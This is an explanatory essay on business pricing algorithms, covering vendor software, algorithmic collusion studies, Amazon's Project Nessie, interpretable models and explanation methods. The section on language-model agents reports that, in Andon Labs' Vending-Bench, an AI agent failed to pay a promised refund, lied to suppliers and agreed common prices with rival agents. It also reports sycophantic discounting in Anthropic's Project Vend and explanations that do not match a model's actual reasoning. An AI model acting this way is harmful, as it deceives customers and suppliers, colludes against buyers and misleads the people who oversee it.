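In practice, clients can often refuse a recommended price. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) adds that choice to a model with many firms. The vendor again adds no markup to the average price and makes prices more sensitive to demand. But each client now has a reason to charge less than the recommendation when demand is strong and more when it is weak. The vendor prevents this by threatening to withdraw the service from clients who do not comply. Harrington discloses that a defendant in litigation over such software had retained him, and that nobody connected with the litigation funded the study.

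If real vendors behave this way, a manager who rejects a recommendation may be serving her firm's immediate interest even when the software works as its designer intended. An executive whose vendor insists that managers follow most recommendations can reasonably ask whose profit that protects. Sharing a vendor with competitors also carries legal risk, and several American cities already restrict the use of such software to set rents.

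### High prices that nobody specified

A firm can know every rule in its system and still not foresee its prices, because they also depend on what other firms' systems do. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of two booksellers on Amazon. One automatically set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule looks harmless alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27 percent in every round, until a book about flies was priced at $24 million. Starting from $100, a price would take about 52 rounds to get that high.

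Learning systems can also reach high prices in a less obvious way. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put simple reinforcement-learning algorithms into a simulated market with two firms. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above what a monopolist would charge, and it stored both firms' prices from the previous period.

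The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for every combination of those two remembered prices and the price it might charge next, which makes 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates how much profit, now and later, will follow from charging that price in that situation. After every period the algorithm revises the entry it has just tried. In the experiment that the researchers examined most closely, the rule was:

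new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The algorithm picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. Nobody instructed the two algorithms to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

Across 1,000 runs, average profits settled 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If each firm would earn 100 under competition and 200 under monopoly, that is an average profit of 185. The figure was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

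High prices alone do not prove collusion, because algorithms that had learned badly might also charge too much. So Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and watched how its rival responded. The rival cut its own price in the next period, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases both prices were back at the old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered total profit for the firm that made it in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 percent. The algorithms had learned to respond to price cuts in a way that made cutting unprofitable, which is what economists mean by collusion.

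Whether the algorithms competed depended heavily on a part of the objective that few executives would think to ask about, the weight on profit one period later. This weight is the 0.95 in the rule and, like the period in the one-page specification, it sets how much later profit counts. When the researchers lowered it to 0.35, the profit gain fell from 85 to 16 percent, and much of the remaining gain could come from the coarse grid of prices.

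There are good reasons to doubt that this happens in shops. With one typical setting, the algorithms needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at five minutes a period. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise much earlier and that firms could train their software in simulations first. But when they paired trained algorithms with unfamiliar opponents, the profit gain dropped to about 20 percent. It then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

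The researchers also acknowledge that both firms used the same kind of algorithm and that neither had lasting changes in its own costs or demand. In a real market, a rival might cut its price to win customers or to clear old stock, and an algorithm that cannot tell which may find it hard to sustain high prices. Schwartz thinks current pricing algorithms cannot discover collusion on their own. He is more worried about simple rules that copy a competitor's price, because they never undercut it.

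### The evidence from German petrol stations

German petrol stations offer the best evidence on whether this matters outside a simulation. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and a national transparency scheme records their prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the software raised a station's margins only where the station had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

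If the software had merely forecast demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises the study and describes a further result, which resembles the simulations. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

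The study's weak point is that the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, because no public record shows it. They looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as how many times a day a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met that test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming available.

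Stations that adopt the software may also differ from those that do not. The researchers therefore treated the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign of support from headquarters, and used that share to estimate the software's effect. This method fails if headquarters changed something else about pricing at the same time. They estimated that margins rose by about 15 percent overall, and by almost 40 percent in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted. An earlier working paper by Assad had estimated 9 percent for stations with competitors and 28 percent for two-station markets. Margins rose in both versions, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

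No one knows which stations shared a vendor. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations used the same program, the higher margins might come from its design rather than from two systems learning to accommodate each other. But the higher margins do not fit Harrington's model well, because in that model a vendor who sells to both competitors does not change the average price. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any brand or software firm behaved anticompetitively.

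A 15 percent rise in margins after a company launches pricing software may reflect weaker competition rather than better pricing. If so, the gain could disappear as soon as one rival changes its software.

### Language-model agents told to make a profit

An executive can write the objective for a language-model agent in a sentence, but its behaviour also depends on habits from its training. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of Anthropic's language model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit and not to run out of money. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat.

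*Project Vend* (2025), a report by Anthropic, describes a shop run by an AI agent whose written objective was profit. The shop lost money, and the agent's prices seemed meant to please customers. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and customers repeatedly talked it into discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too ready to agree.

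In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, with newer models and better tools. The shop now mostly avoided losses, and Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as having the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second agent, which acted as the manager, did less well, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

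Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a vending machine over many months. In the first results, from February 2025, the best models earned more on average than a human at the same task, but some runs failed after the agent misread a delivery schedule. A year later, Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a simulated year. It turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, but it also promised a customer a refund and did not pay it, and made false claims to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with competing machines, it proposed common prices to the other agents, and they agreed.

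Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, so it might act differently with real customers. The instruction to do whatever it took may also have affected its behaviour. But the two trials went wrong in opposite ways even though the goal in both was profit, so a one-sentence instruction to make a profit is not enough for such an agent. The instructions also have to say what the agent may not do to increase profit, including deceiving customers and discussing prices with competitors. Agents that write messages can explicitly agree on prices, whereas Calvano and colleagues' algorithms could only react to each other's prices.

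### Amazon's Project Nessie

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, sued Amazon over several practices, including its use of a pricing algorithm known internally as Project Nessie. The FTC alleges that the algorithm predicted whether other online shops would follow if Amazon raised the price of a product. It alleges that Amazon raised prices where this was likely and kept them high if the other shops followed. According to Schwartz's summary of the complaint, Amazon developed and used the tool for roughly a decade, paused it at times to avoid detection, and made more than $1 billion in additional profit.

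Amazon disputes this. In asking the court to dismiss the suit, it argued that the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct and had failed to identify harm to consumers, according to a news report by Shepardson. In 2023, a spokesman said that Nessie's purpose was to stop Amazon's automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that the company had scrapped the project years earlier because it did not work as intended.

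The two sides therefore disagree about the objective. A program that prevents ruinously low prices and one that looks for profitable increases could make the same price change, so internal documents showing what the tool maximised and how Amazon measured its success would be better evidence than the prices.

If the FTC is right, Amazon predicted that other retailers' software would follow its price increases, and it did. A retailer whose rule is to match Amazon has in effect let Amazon choose its price, whatever objective is written in its own specification. Its executives can check for this by asking what their system would do if a large competitor raised a price by 10 percent for no apparent reason.

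No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In September 2024 the judge allowed the FTC's case to proceed, including the claim about Nessie, but dismissed some of the states' accompanying claims (Fortune, 2024). New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their claims over the project in March 2025, according to Law360. The judge later moved the trial from October 2026 to 9 February 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial rescheduled to February 2027*, 2025), and in December 2025 both sides proposed a further delay to 29 March 2027 (MLex, 2025).

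## Choosing a system simple enough to read

Once a firm knows what its system should maximise, it has to choose a kind of model. It can pick an interpretable one, such as a short list of rules, or a more complex one that may earn more but that nobody can follow. The choice is easiest before the firm buys or builds anything, because it can still ask for both and compare them.

### Rudin's case for readable models

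The best-known argument for readable models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she calls it a myth that a more accurate model must be harder to read. Her claim is mainly about structured data, or tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as a customer's age or last purchase. She writes that neural networks and simple rules often perform about equally well on such data once somebody has prepared the columns carefully. Much of a retailer's sales and customer data is in this form.

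Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. She compares it with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm found these rules in data from a Florida county, where their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

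This is weaker evidence than it looks, because COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks people could read it if the owner published it. Her work on failures in New York's electricity grid is a better test. The algorithms there differed in performance by at most 1 percent. But because the team could read the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

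Rudin also offers a theory, though not a proof, of why simple models might do well in many fields. Many different models fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and if that group is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) develops the argument for data with a lot of random variation. Sales of single products vary a lot by chance, so the argument could well apply to pricing.

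She concedes that readable models take more computing and knowledge of the business to build, and that many organisations lack analysts who could do it. She considers the effort worthwhile for high-stakes decisions such as parole. A wrong discount on a pair of boots costs a few euros, so a retailer can't simply adopt her conclusion.

Rudin suggests that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate a readable alternative would be. A retail executive can ask a vendor for a similar comparison, but it should be of profit, because a less accurate model can earn more. *Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning Finding Optimal Product Displays on Alibaba* (2022) describes a field experiment on choosing which products to show each visitor. A standard statistical model of customer choice predicted purchases less accurately than the machine-learning system it was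 tested against, but brought in significantly more revenue per visit.

### Where a short rule falls behind

A complex system can set better prices because the right price often depends on several things at once. A discount may pay off for boots in Sweden in October, but not for boots in Spain or for sandals anywhere. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and nobody can keep 1,024 rules in mind. A rule short enough to read has to treat many of these combinations alike.

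That does little harm if the products and customers are similar, but more in a firm with as many products and markets as Zalando. Huelden and colleagues warn that the uniform prices set by Zalando's managers may not reflect differences between products or markets that an algorithm would detect. A short rule would also leave out many of these differences.

A firm can also constrain a model without making it fully transparent. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with only a few constraints on their form. Zalando's forecaster is closer to the latter. Nobody can read it, but one constraint ensures that it never predicts lower demand for a product because of a bigger discount.

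### Finding a one-sentence coupon rule

In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), Walter Zhang of the Wharton School shows how to choose which customers get a promotion using a rule that earns as much as possible but is short enough for a salesperson to tell a customer in one sentence. That sentence must be the whole policy, with no hidden calculation behind it.

The method first turns the firm's customer data into yes-or-no clauses. For spending in November, for example, the clauses are "spent nothing", "spent less than the typical buyer" and "spent more than the typical buyer". It then joins clauses into sentences with "and", "or" or "either but not both", and can put "not" before any clause. Zhang focuses on sentences with at most five clauses, because people struggle to follow longer ones.

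Next, the method scores each sentence by the profit it would have made, estimated from a trial in which the firm sent coupons at random. The method counts only the customers the sentence selects who got a coupon and the customers it doesn't select who got none. If half of all customers got a coupon, each customer counted stands for two.

The method builds a sentence one clause at a time, because scoring every possible sentence would take too long. It finds the best single clause, keeps it, then finds the best second clause to add, and then the best third. This takes about 5,400 attempts, whereas 50 columns of data with three clauses for each allow 243 million different three-clause sentences. The method can miss the best sentence, because two clauses may work well together even if neither works well alone.

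Zhang applied the method to an American electronics retailer that had mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households in 2003. He built the rule using 80 percent of the customers and tested it on the rest. The rule sends the coupon to customers who either bought at least two items over the last two Christmas seasons and spent less than $200 over the last two springs, or were in the lower half of spenders during last year's holiday promotion.

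In the test, this rule earned $2.80 per customer, compared with $2.42 for mailing everyone. The best complex model, a neural network, earned $3.03. The retailer would give up 23 cents per customer, or 7.5 percent of its profit from the campaign, to use a policy that fits in one sentence. The rule did about as well as two other standard machine-learning methods, which earned $2.78 and $2.70.

The neural network and the one-sentence rule each selected about 18 percent of customers, but only about a third of the customers the network selected were also on the rule's list. The two lists still earned similar profits, which fits Rudin's theory that many different models can be almost equally good.

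The 23-cent figure is uncertain. Each profit has a standard error of about 25 cents, and Zhang reports that the difference between them is not statistically significant. He also chose the neural network as the benchmark because it had earned the most among several complex models in the same test. Chance usually inflates the top result in such a comparison a little, so the true gap may be smaller.

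The profit formula also has no separate term for the $10 discount. It assumes a 45 percent margin and subtracts 37 cents for postage. If coupon recipients bought at that December's overall rate of 3.6 percent and every buyer used the coupon, the discount would cost another 36 cents per coupon mailed. The omission probably has little effect on the comparison with the neural network, since both policies send about the same number of coupons, but it makes mailing everyone look more profitable than it was.

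Zhang thinks the one-sentence rule did well because this retailer's customers differed little in their response to the coupon. He expects complex models to outperform it where customers differ more or the firm has more data. His study covers one coupon at one retailer more than twenty years ago, and the rule decides only who gets a fixed discount, which is much simpler than setting thousands of prices.

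### Turning a pricing model into a tree

*Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization* (Biggs, Sun and Ettl, 2020) presents a method for setting prices with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a price. The method first trains a complex model, the "teacher", to predict how likely each customer is to buy at each price, then uses those predictions to build the tree.

Suppose a shop can charge €2 or €3 for a punnet of strawberries. The teacher model predicts that of 100 shoppers with low incomes, 60 would buy at €2 and 30 at €3. Of 100 with high incomes, 50 would buy at €2 and 45 at €3. The best single price is €3, which brings in €225. If the shop charges the first group €2 and the second €3, it takes €120 plus €135, or €255, so asking about income adds €30. The method tries every possible question, keeps the one that adds the most revenue, and repeats this within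 each group. After three levels of questions, the tree has at most eight prices.

Biggs and colleagues tried this on two years of purchases by 2,500 American households. The resulting tree set the price of a pound of strawberries at $1.49 for low-income families and $2.99 for older, high-income shoppers with children. Compared with the shop's existing prices, predicted revenue was up to 67 percent higher for strawberries and 22 percent higher for milk. But no customer paid the new prices. A second model, trained on separate data from the same shop, predicted how people would respond, and it may share the teacher model's mistakes. The method also maximised revenue, not profit. Still, an executive can quickly see that this tree charges some families twice as much as others, and can reject it for that reason.

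They also worked with an airline, which has to file its fare rules with an outside company and so needs to limit their number. The teacher used 65 facts about each ticket, while the trees used only six, including how far ahead the passenger booked. The trees again raised predicted revenue.

How much a tree loses depends on how many facts affect demand. Biggs and colleagues proved an upper limit on the loss, and part of that limit shrinks as the tree gets deeper. Each extra level of questions halves that part if the price depends on one fact, but halving it takes 20 more levels if the price depends on 20 facts. A full tree with 20 levels has over a million prices. Actual losses can be far below the limit.

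In the simulations, where the true demand was known, the trees' prices earned on average 2 percent less than perfect prices when one fact mattered. When five of 20 facts mattered, they earned 27 percent less. Some of that loss came from having only 5,000 sales records to learn from, which would have hurt a complex model too.

Zhang advises against deriving a simple rule from a complex model, since the rule can inherit the model's errors. A one-sentence rule built to imitate his neural network earned only $2.59 per customer, though he had less data to build it with. Biggs and colleagues agree that a decision tree should not simply copy the complex model's prices, so theirs looks for the prices that bring in the most revenue. A firm that has run a randomized trial can follow Zhang and fit the rule directly. A firm with only past sales data has a reason to use a complex model first. Its managers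 may have charged more where they expected customers to pay more, and the model can correct for this as far as the data record the managers' reasons.

### Working out what simplicity costs

A firm can measure the cost of simplicity with Zhang's scoring method and a random trial of its own. Suppose 20,000 customers took part in a trial in which a random half got a coupon, and the firm used none of their data to build either model. The readable rule would send coupons to 4,000 of them. Of these, the 2,000 who did get one brought in €8.00 each after all costs. Of the 16,000 it would leave out, the 8,000 who got no coupon brought in €2.00 each. The rule's estimated profit per customer is:

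(4,000 × €8.00 + 16,000 × €2.00) ÷ 20,000 = €3.20

The complex model picks a different 4,000. If the corresponding averages are €8.50 and €2.05, it earns €3.34 per customer. Choosing the simple system therefore costs 14 cents per customer, or €168,000 a year for a firm with 100,000 customers and a monthly campaign. An analyst should repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the customers to see how much of the 14 cents could be due to chance. For prices, the trial has to vary the price at random. Without a trial, the firm can only compare predictions, as Biggs and colleagues did.

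The firm then has to weigh this cost against the cost of errors that would go unnoticed in the complex model. Both models will sometimes go wrong, so only the extra damage under the complex model counts. Suppose a faulty data feed costs €50,000 a month, and staff would notice it after one month with the readable rule but six with the complex model. Each fault then costs €250,000 more under the complex model. With one fault every two years, the extra damage averages €125,000 a year, and the complex model is still better by €43,000 a year. With one fault a year, the readable rule is better by €82,000 a year.

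The firm can measure the €168,000 but has to estimate how often faults occur and how long they last, perhaps from records of past incidents. The result also depends on the assumption that staff notice faults sooner when they can read the rule.

### Do people supervise readable models better?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's full formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, for example, and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment. All versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment.

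People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed the hidden eight-fact model. Most people would have done better to follow either one exactly.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same happened in the second experiment, which used prices scaled down to typical American levels.

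In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the two groups corrected the mistake about equally. In the fourth, the group that saw the formula again did worse, but the difference was no longer significant when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment itself.

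The participants were not property experts, earned at most $2.50, and saw only one type of model. A pricing manager who uses the same rule for months might learn its weaknesses. The researchers found the model's weakness by reading its formula, and chose the apartment with three bathrooms to exploit it. So a readable model may help someone who studies it in advance, even if it distracts someone working through individual cases.

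Later studies have mixed results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for bicycles with a transparent or an opaque model. The average error was slightly smaller with the transparent model (108.75 versus 115.90), but the difference was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found a clear benefit for workers looking for defects, but those workers used heatmaps that explained an opaque model rather than a model they could read.

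Of these studies, the field experiment by DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) is the closest to pricing work because it took place at a large fashion company. According to MIT Sloan, staff accepted advice more often from the model they could not interpret, which was harder to question. Accepting advice more often does not by itself mean that they made better decisions.

A firm that chooses a readable model should therefore give someone time, before the model goes live, to study its rule and list the cases it is likely to get wrong. The system can then flag those cases when they come up, as the message did in the fourth experiment. Managers can also write down their own price for a flagged product before they see the system's.

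## Asking for explanations and checking them

A firm that keeps an opaque system can ask for after-the-fact explanations of what the system does. Several methods produce these explanations, but they address different questions, so two correct answers to "why is this price so high?" can seem to contradict each other.

Suppose a shop usually charges €20 for a toaster. Its system charges €22 when only stock is low and €21 when only a rival has raised its price. This week both were true, and the system charged €26.

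| What the executive wants to know | Method | Answer for the toaster |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors moved this price? | Shapley values | Low stock added €3.50 and the rival's rise €2.50 |
| What would have changed it? | Counterfactual | Without the rival's rise, the price would be €22 |
| How does the system behave in general? | Response curve or surrogate model | Low stock adds €2 if the rival's price is normal and €5 if it has risen |
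| How can we say it in words? | Language-model narrative | "Stock is low and a rival has raised its price, so we raised ours" |

### Dividing up a price change

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the system's inputs, and the winnings are the €6 by which the toaster's price exceeds the usual €20.

The method adds the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change it makes. If low stock comes first, the price goes from €20 to €22 and then to €26, so stock gets €2 and the rival's rise gets €4. If the rival's rise comes first, the price goes from €20 to €21 and then to €26, so the rival's rise gets €1 and stock gets €5. Each input's Shapley value is its average credit over both orders, which is €3.50 for stock and €2.50 for the rival's rise. The credits always add up to the total price change, here €6.

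Ten inputs can come in more than 3.6 million orders, so software uses shortcuts or a sample. The best-known program is called SHAP.

The credits depend on the starting point. The toaster example started from the toaster's usual price, but SHAP normally starts from the system's average output over all its data. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) point out in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* that this average may not correspond to any real case. In a shop that sells toasters and televisions, the main explanation for a toaster's price might be that the product is a toaster rather than a television. An executive who receives Shapley values should therefore ask what price they start from.

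Inputs that measure nearly the same thing also distort the result. Suppose the system uses both the number of toasters left and the number of weeks until they run out, and either is enough to make it react. The two stock measures now get €1.50 each, and the rival's rise gets €3.00. The rival's rise now ranks first instead of second, even though the system still responds to the same events with the same price. An analyst can avoid this by treating overlapping inputs as one before calculating.

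### Asking what would have changed the output

*Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the decision. A program finds it by changing inputs, running the system again, and keeping the smallest change that works.

Without the rival's rise, the toaster would cost €22, which is €4 less, although the rise's Shapley value is only €2.50. Without low stock, the toaster would cost €5 less. These two reductions add up to €9, more than the whole increase, because €3 of the increase occurs only when both things happen, so removing either one removes all €3. Shapley values split that €3 equally between the two causes.

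Counterfactuals suit yes-or-no decisions best. Suppose the system sends a coupon to every customer who scores above 50, and one customer scores 80, including 20 points for her years with the shop. Her loyalty may have a high Shapley value, but she would have got the coupon without it. To use a counterfactual on a price, the executive has to choose a threshold, for example by asking what would have kept the toaster at €22 or less.

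That question has two correct answers: normal stock and no price rise by the rival. The first is more useful because the shop can order more toasters but can't control its rival. Greene and colleagues describe a rejected job applicant who could have got an interview by learning Python, taking an MBA or being three years older, so somebody has to choose which of these to tell her.

Neither method shows that €26 is a good price. If the shop pays €12 for each toaster and would sell 20 at €22 but only 10 at €26, its profit is €140 at the higher price instead of €200 at the lower one. Both explanations would be the same even in that case, because they describe how the system reached €26 and not how customers respond to it.

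### Describing the system as a whole

To draw a response curve, an analyst changes one input in steps, holds the others fixed, and records the system's output each time. A curve of price against stock could show that the system raises prices when the warehouse is full, which would be worth investigating.

A single curve can hide how one factor's effect depends on another. Low stock adds €2 to the toaster's price in ordinary weeks and €5 after a rival's price rise. A curve that averages the two equally would show an increase of €3.50, which never occurs. The analyst should draw separate curves for the situations that matter and leave out combinations that could not happen in the shop.

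A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, trained to imitate the complex one. It learns from the system's prices instead of from sales. Unlike an interpretable model, it does not set the prices.

For the toaster, the best formula that adds the two effects starts at €19.25 and adds €3.50 for low stock and €2.50 for the rival's rise. It misses all four of the system's prices by 75 cents. If the two events rarely coincide, a formula fitted to past weeks will be close to €20, plus €2 for low stock and €1 for the rival's rise. That formula is almost always right, but it predicts €23 for the one week the director asks about, when the system charges €26. She therefore needs to know a surrogate's accuracy on unusual cases like this one, as well as its overall accuracy.

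### Putting the reasons into words

Most executives would rather read a sentence than a list of numbers, and a language model can write one. In the simplest arrangement, the pricing system sets the price, another method explains it, and the language model turns the explanation into prose. The wording cannot change the price, but the language model may still add a plausible reason that was not in the original explanation.

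Readers may not notice when an explanation has no analysis of the system behind it. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) compared 594 explanations that language models wrote with or without the output of an explanation method. Ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, and ratings of relevance to experts differed only slightly.

A more ambitious approach has the language model make the decision as well as explain it. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, trained a small model on American mortgage applications from 2024. For each application, the model writes out its reasoning, condenses that into a short explanation, and then approves or denies the loan. During training, the software generates several complete answers to each application and reinforces those that match the lender's actual decision. Because the explanation comes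 before the decision, this also favours explanations that lead to correct decisions.

A second round of training, on messages to applicants, rewarded polite wording and short, simple sentences. The part of the model trained for correct decisions was left unchanged during this round.

The version for loan officers matched the lender's decision in 84.5 percent of cases, up from 62.7 percent before training. A standard model built from decision trees reached 88.1 percent. Lenders approved about three-quarters of the applications, so a program that approved everyone would have scored about 75 percent.

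Three loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations to the untrained model's in 24 of 30 pairs. Members of the public preferred its messages in 418 of 536 comparisons. These preferences may partly reflect better decisions rather than better explanations, because the trained model was also right more often. Readers' preferences also don't show that the stated reasons determined the decision.

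Cheng and colleagues conclude that training for tone did not materially change the model's decisions. Accuracy on applicants' messages fell only slightly, from 84.0 to 82.5 percent. But the decisions appear to have changed more than that. Of the applications that lenders had denied, the model approved roughly 30 percent before this training and roughly 60 percent after it. It also approved more of the applications that lenders had accepted, which kept overall accuracy nearly level. The agent in Anthropic's office shop had a similar problem, giving away discounts because it agreed too readily. A firm that asks one model both to decide and to be pleasant should recheck the model's decisions whenever it changes the tone.

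A language model's stated reasons can also have little to do with its output. Cheng and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and others on convincing explanations that do not match the model's actual decision process. A pricing agent might write that it cut a price to clear stock when it had reacted to an angry message from a customer. Staff can check by rerunning the case several times without the message. If the agent consistently leaves the price alone, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

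### Whether explanations improve decisions

For several years the standard reference on this question was *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. They received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only its answer and confidence level, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. Around 100 participants per task saw each version of the advice.

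On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88 percent of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the law school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more willing to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were therefore more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall figures hid these opposite effects. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did somewhat better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on that task were easy to spot.

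Researchers also tried showing people arguments for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to follow the AI blindly, but their final answers were no more accurate. Similarly, an executive who becomes suspicious of an algorithm's price still has to find a better one.

In two later experiments, experts did benefit from explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* tested Siemens factory workers who looked for defects in electronic products, and 113 American radiologists who looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, and a random half also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image it was based on. The study measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a defect or lesion. Workers who saw the heatmap scored 96.3 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for those who didn't.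 Radiologists scored 83.8 percent with the heatmap and 79.1 percent without it.

The study's figures can be converted into the two error rates used earlier for Anna and Ben:

| | Over-reliance, score only | Over-reliance, with heatmap | Under-reliance, score only | Under-reliance, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens workers | 13.6% | 3.1% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Radiologists | 42.3% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% |

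At Siemens, the heatmaps reduced both kinds of error: rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. The radiologists improved only because they rejected fewer correct answers. They accepted slightly more wrong ones, though that increase may be due to chance.

When a heatmap highlighted a missing component, the workers could look at the spot, compare it with a picture of a product without defects, and decide in about five seconds. A pricing manager who reads that a rival's price increase added €2.50 to the algorithm's price can check whether the rival raised its price, but not whether €2.50 was the right response.

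An explanation also has to contain something the reader doesn't know. A category manager who already knows that her boots are selling slowly may not know that customers in three countries have started returning them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but did little for people judging whether a text was positive, because they added almost nothing to what those people could already see. The paper recommends first watching people work without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lacked. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026), a research group at Northwestern University, has adapted SHAP for this purpose.

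Experienced users may benefit least from explanations, or even do worse with them. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with a software agent. A group of 14 without explanations averaged 125 points, and a group of 24 with them averaged 114. The groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. One suggested reason for the lower score is that explanations disrupt the picture of the agent that experienced users have already formed.

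### What the meta-analyses add

Meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, also have mixed results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

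The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations, but this doesn't show that explanations help people catch mistakes. The gain was also larger when the AI was better than the people it advised, and anything that makes people agree more with a strong AI will raise their scores. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

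In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 older studies, checking whether participants found out the correct answer after each case. They compared the performance of people working with an AI with that of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, but this estimate comes from only 24 results and the true effect could be zero.

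None of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback also doesn't guarantee a benefit, since Bansal and colleagues' participants got it after every answer and still did not benefit. Still, people plausibly need to see which explanations came with bad advice before they can use explanations well. Feedback on pricing is late and noisy, which Berger and colleagues would expect to hinder learning. A firm could improve it by showing managers each month how the system's sales forecasts turned out, grouped by the main reason given in the explanation.

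### Explanations that confirm what people believe

Wan and colleagues argue that explanations can make decisions worse even when the algorithm is accurate. People notice reasons they already believe in, feel more certain, and then treat equally good predictions differently.

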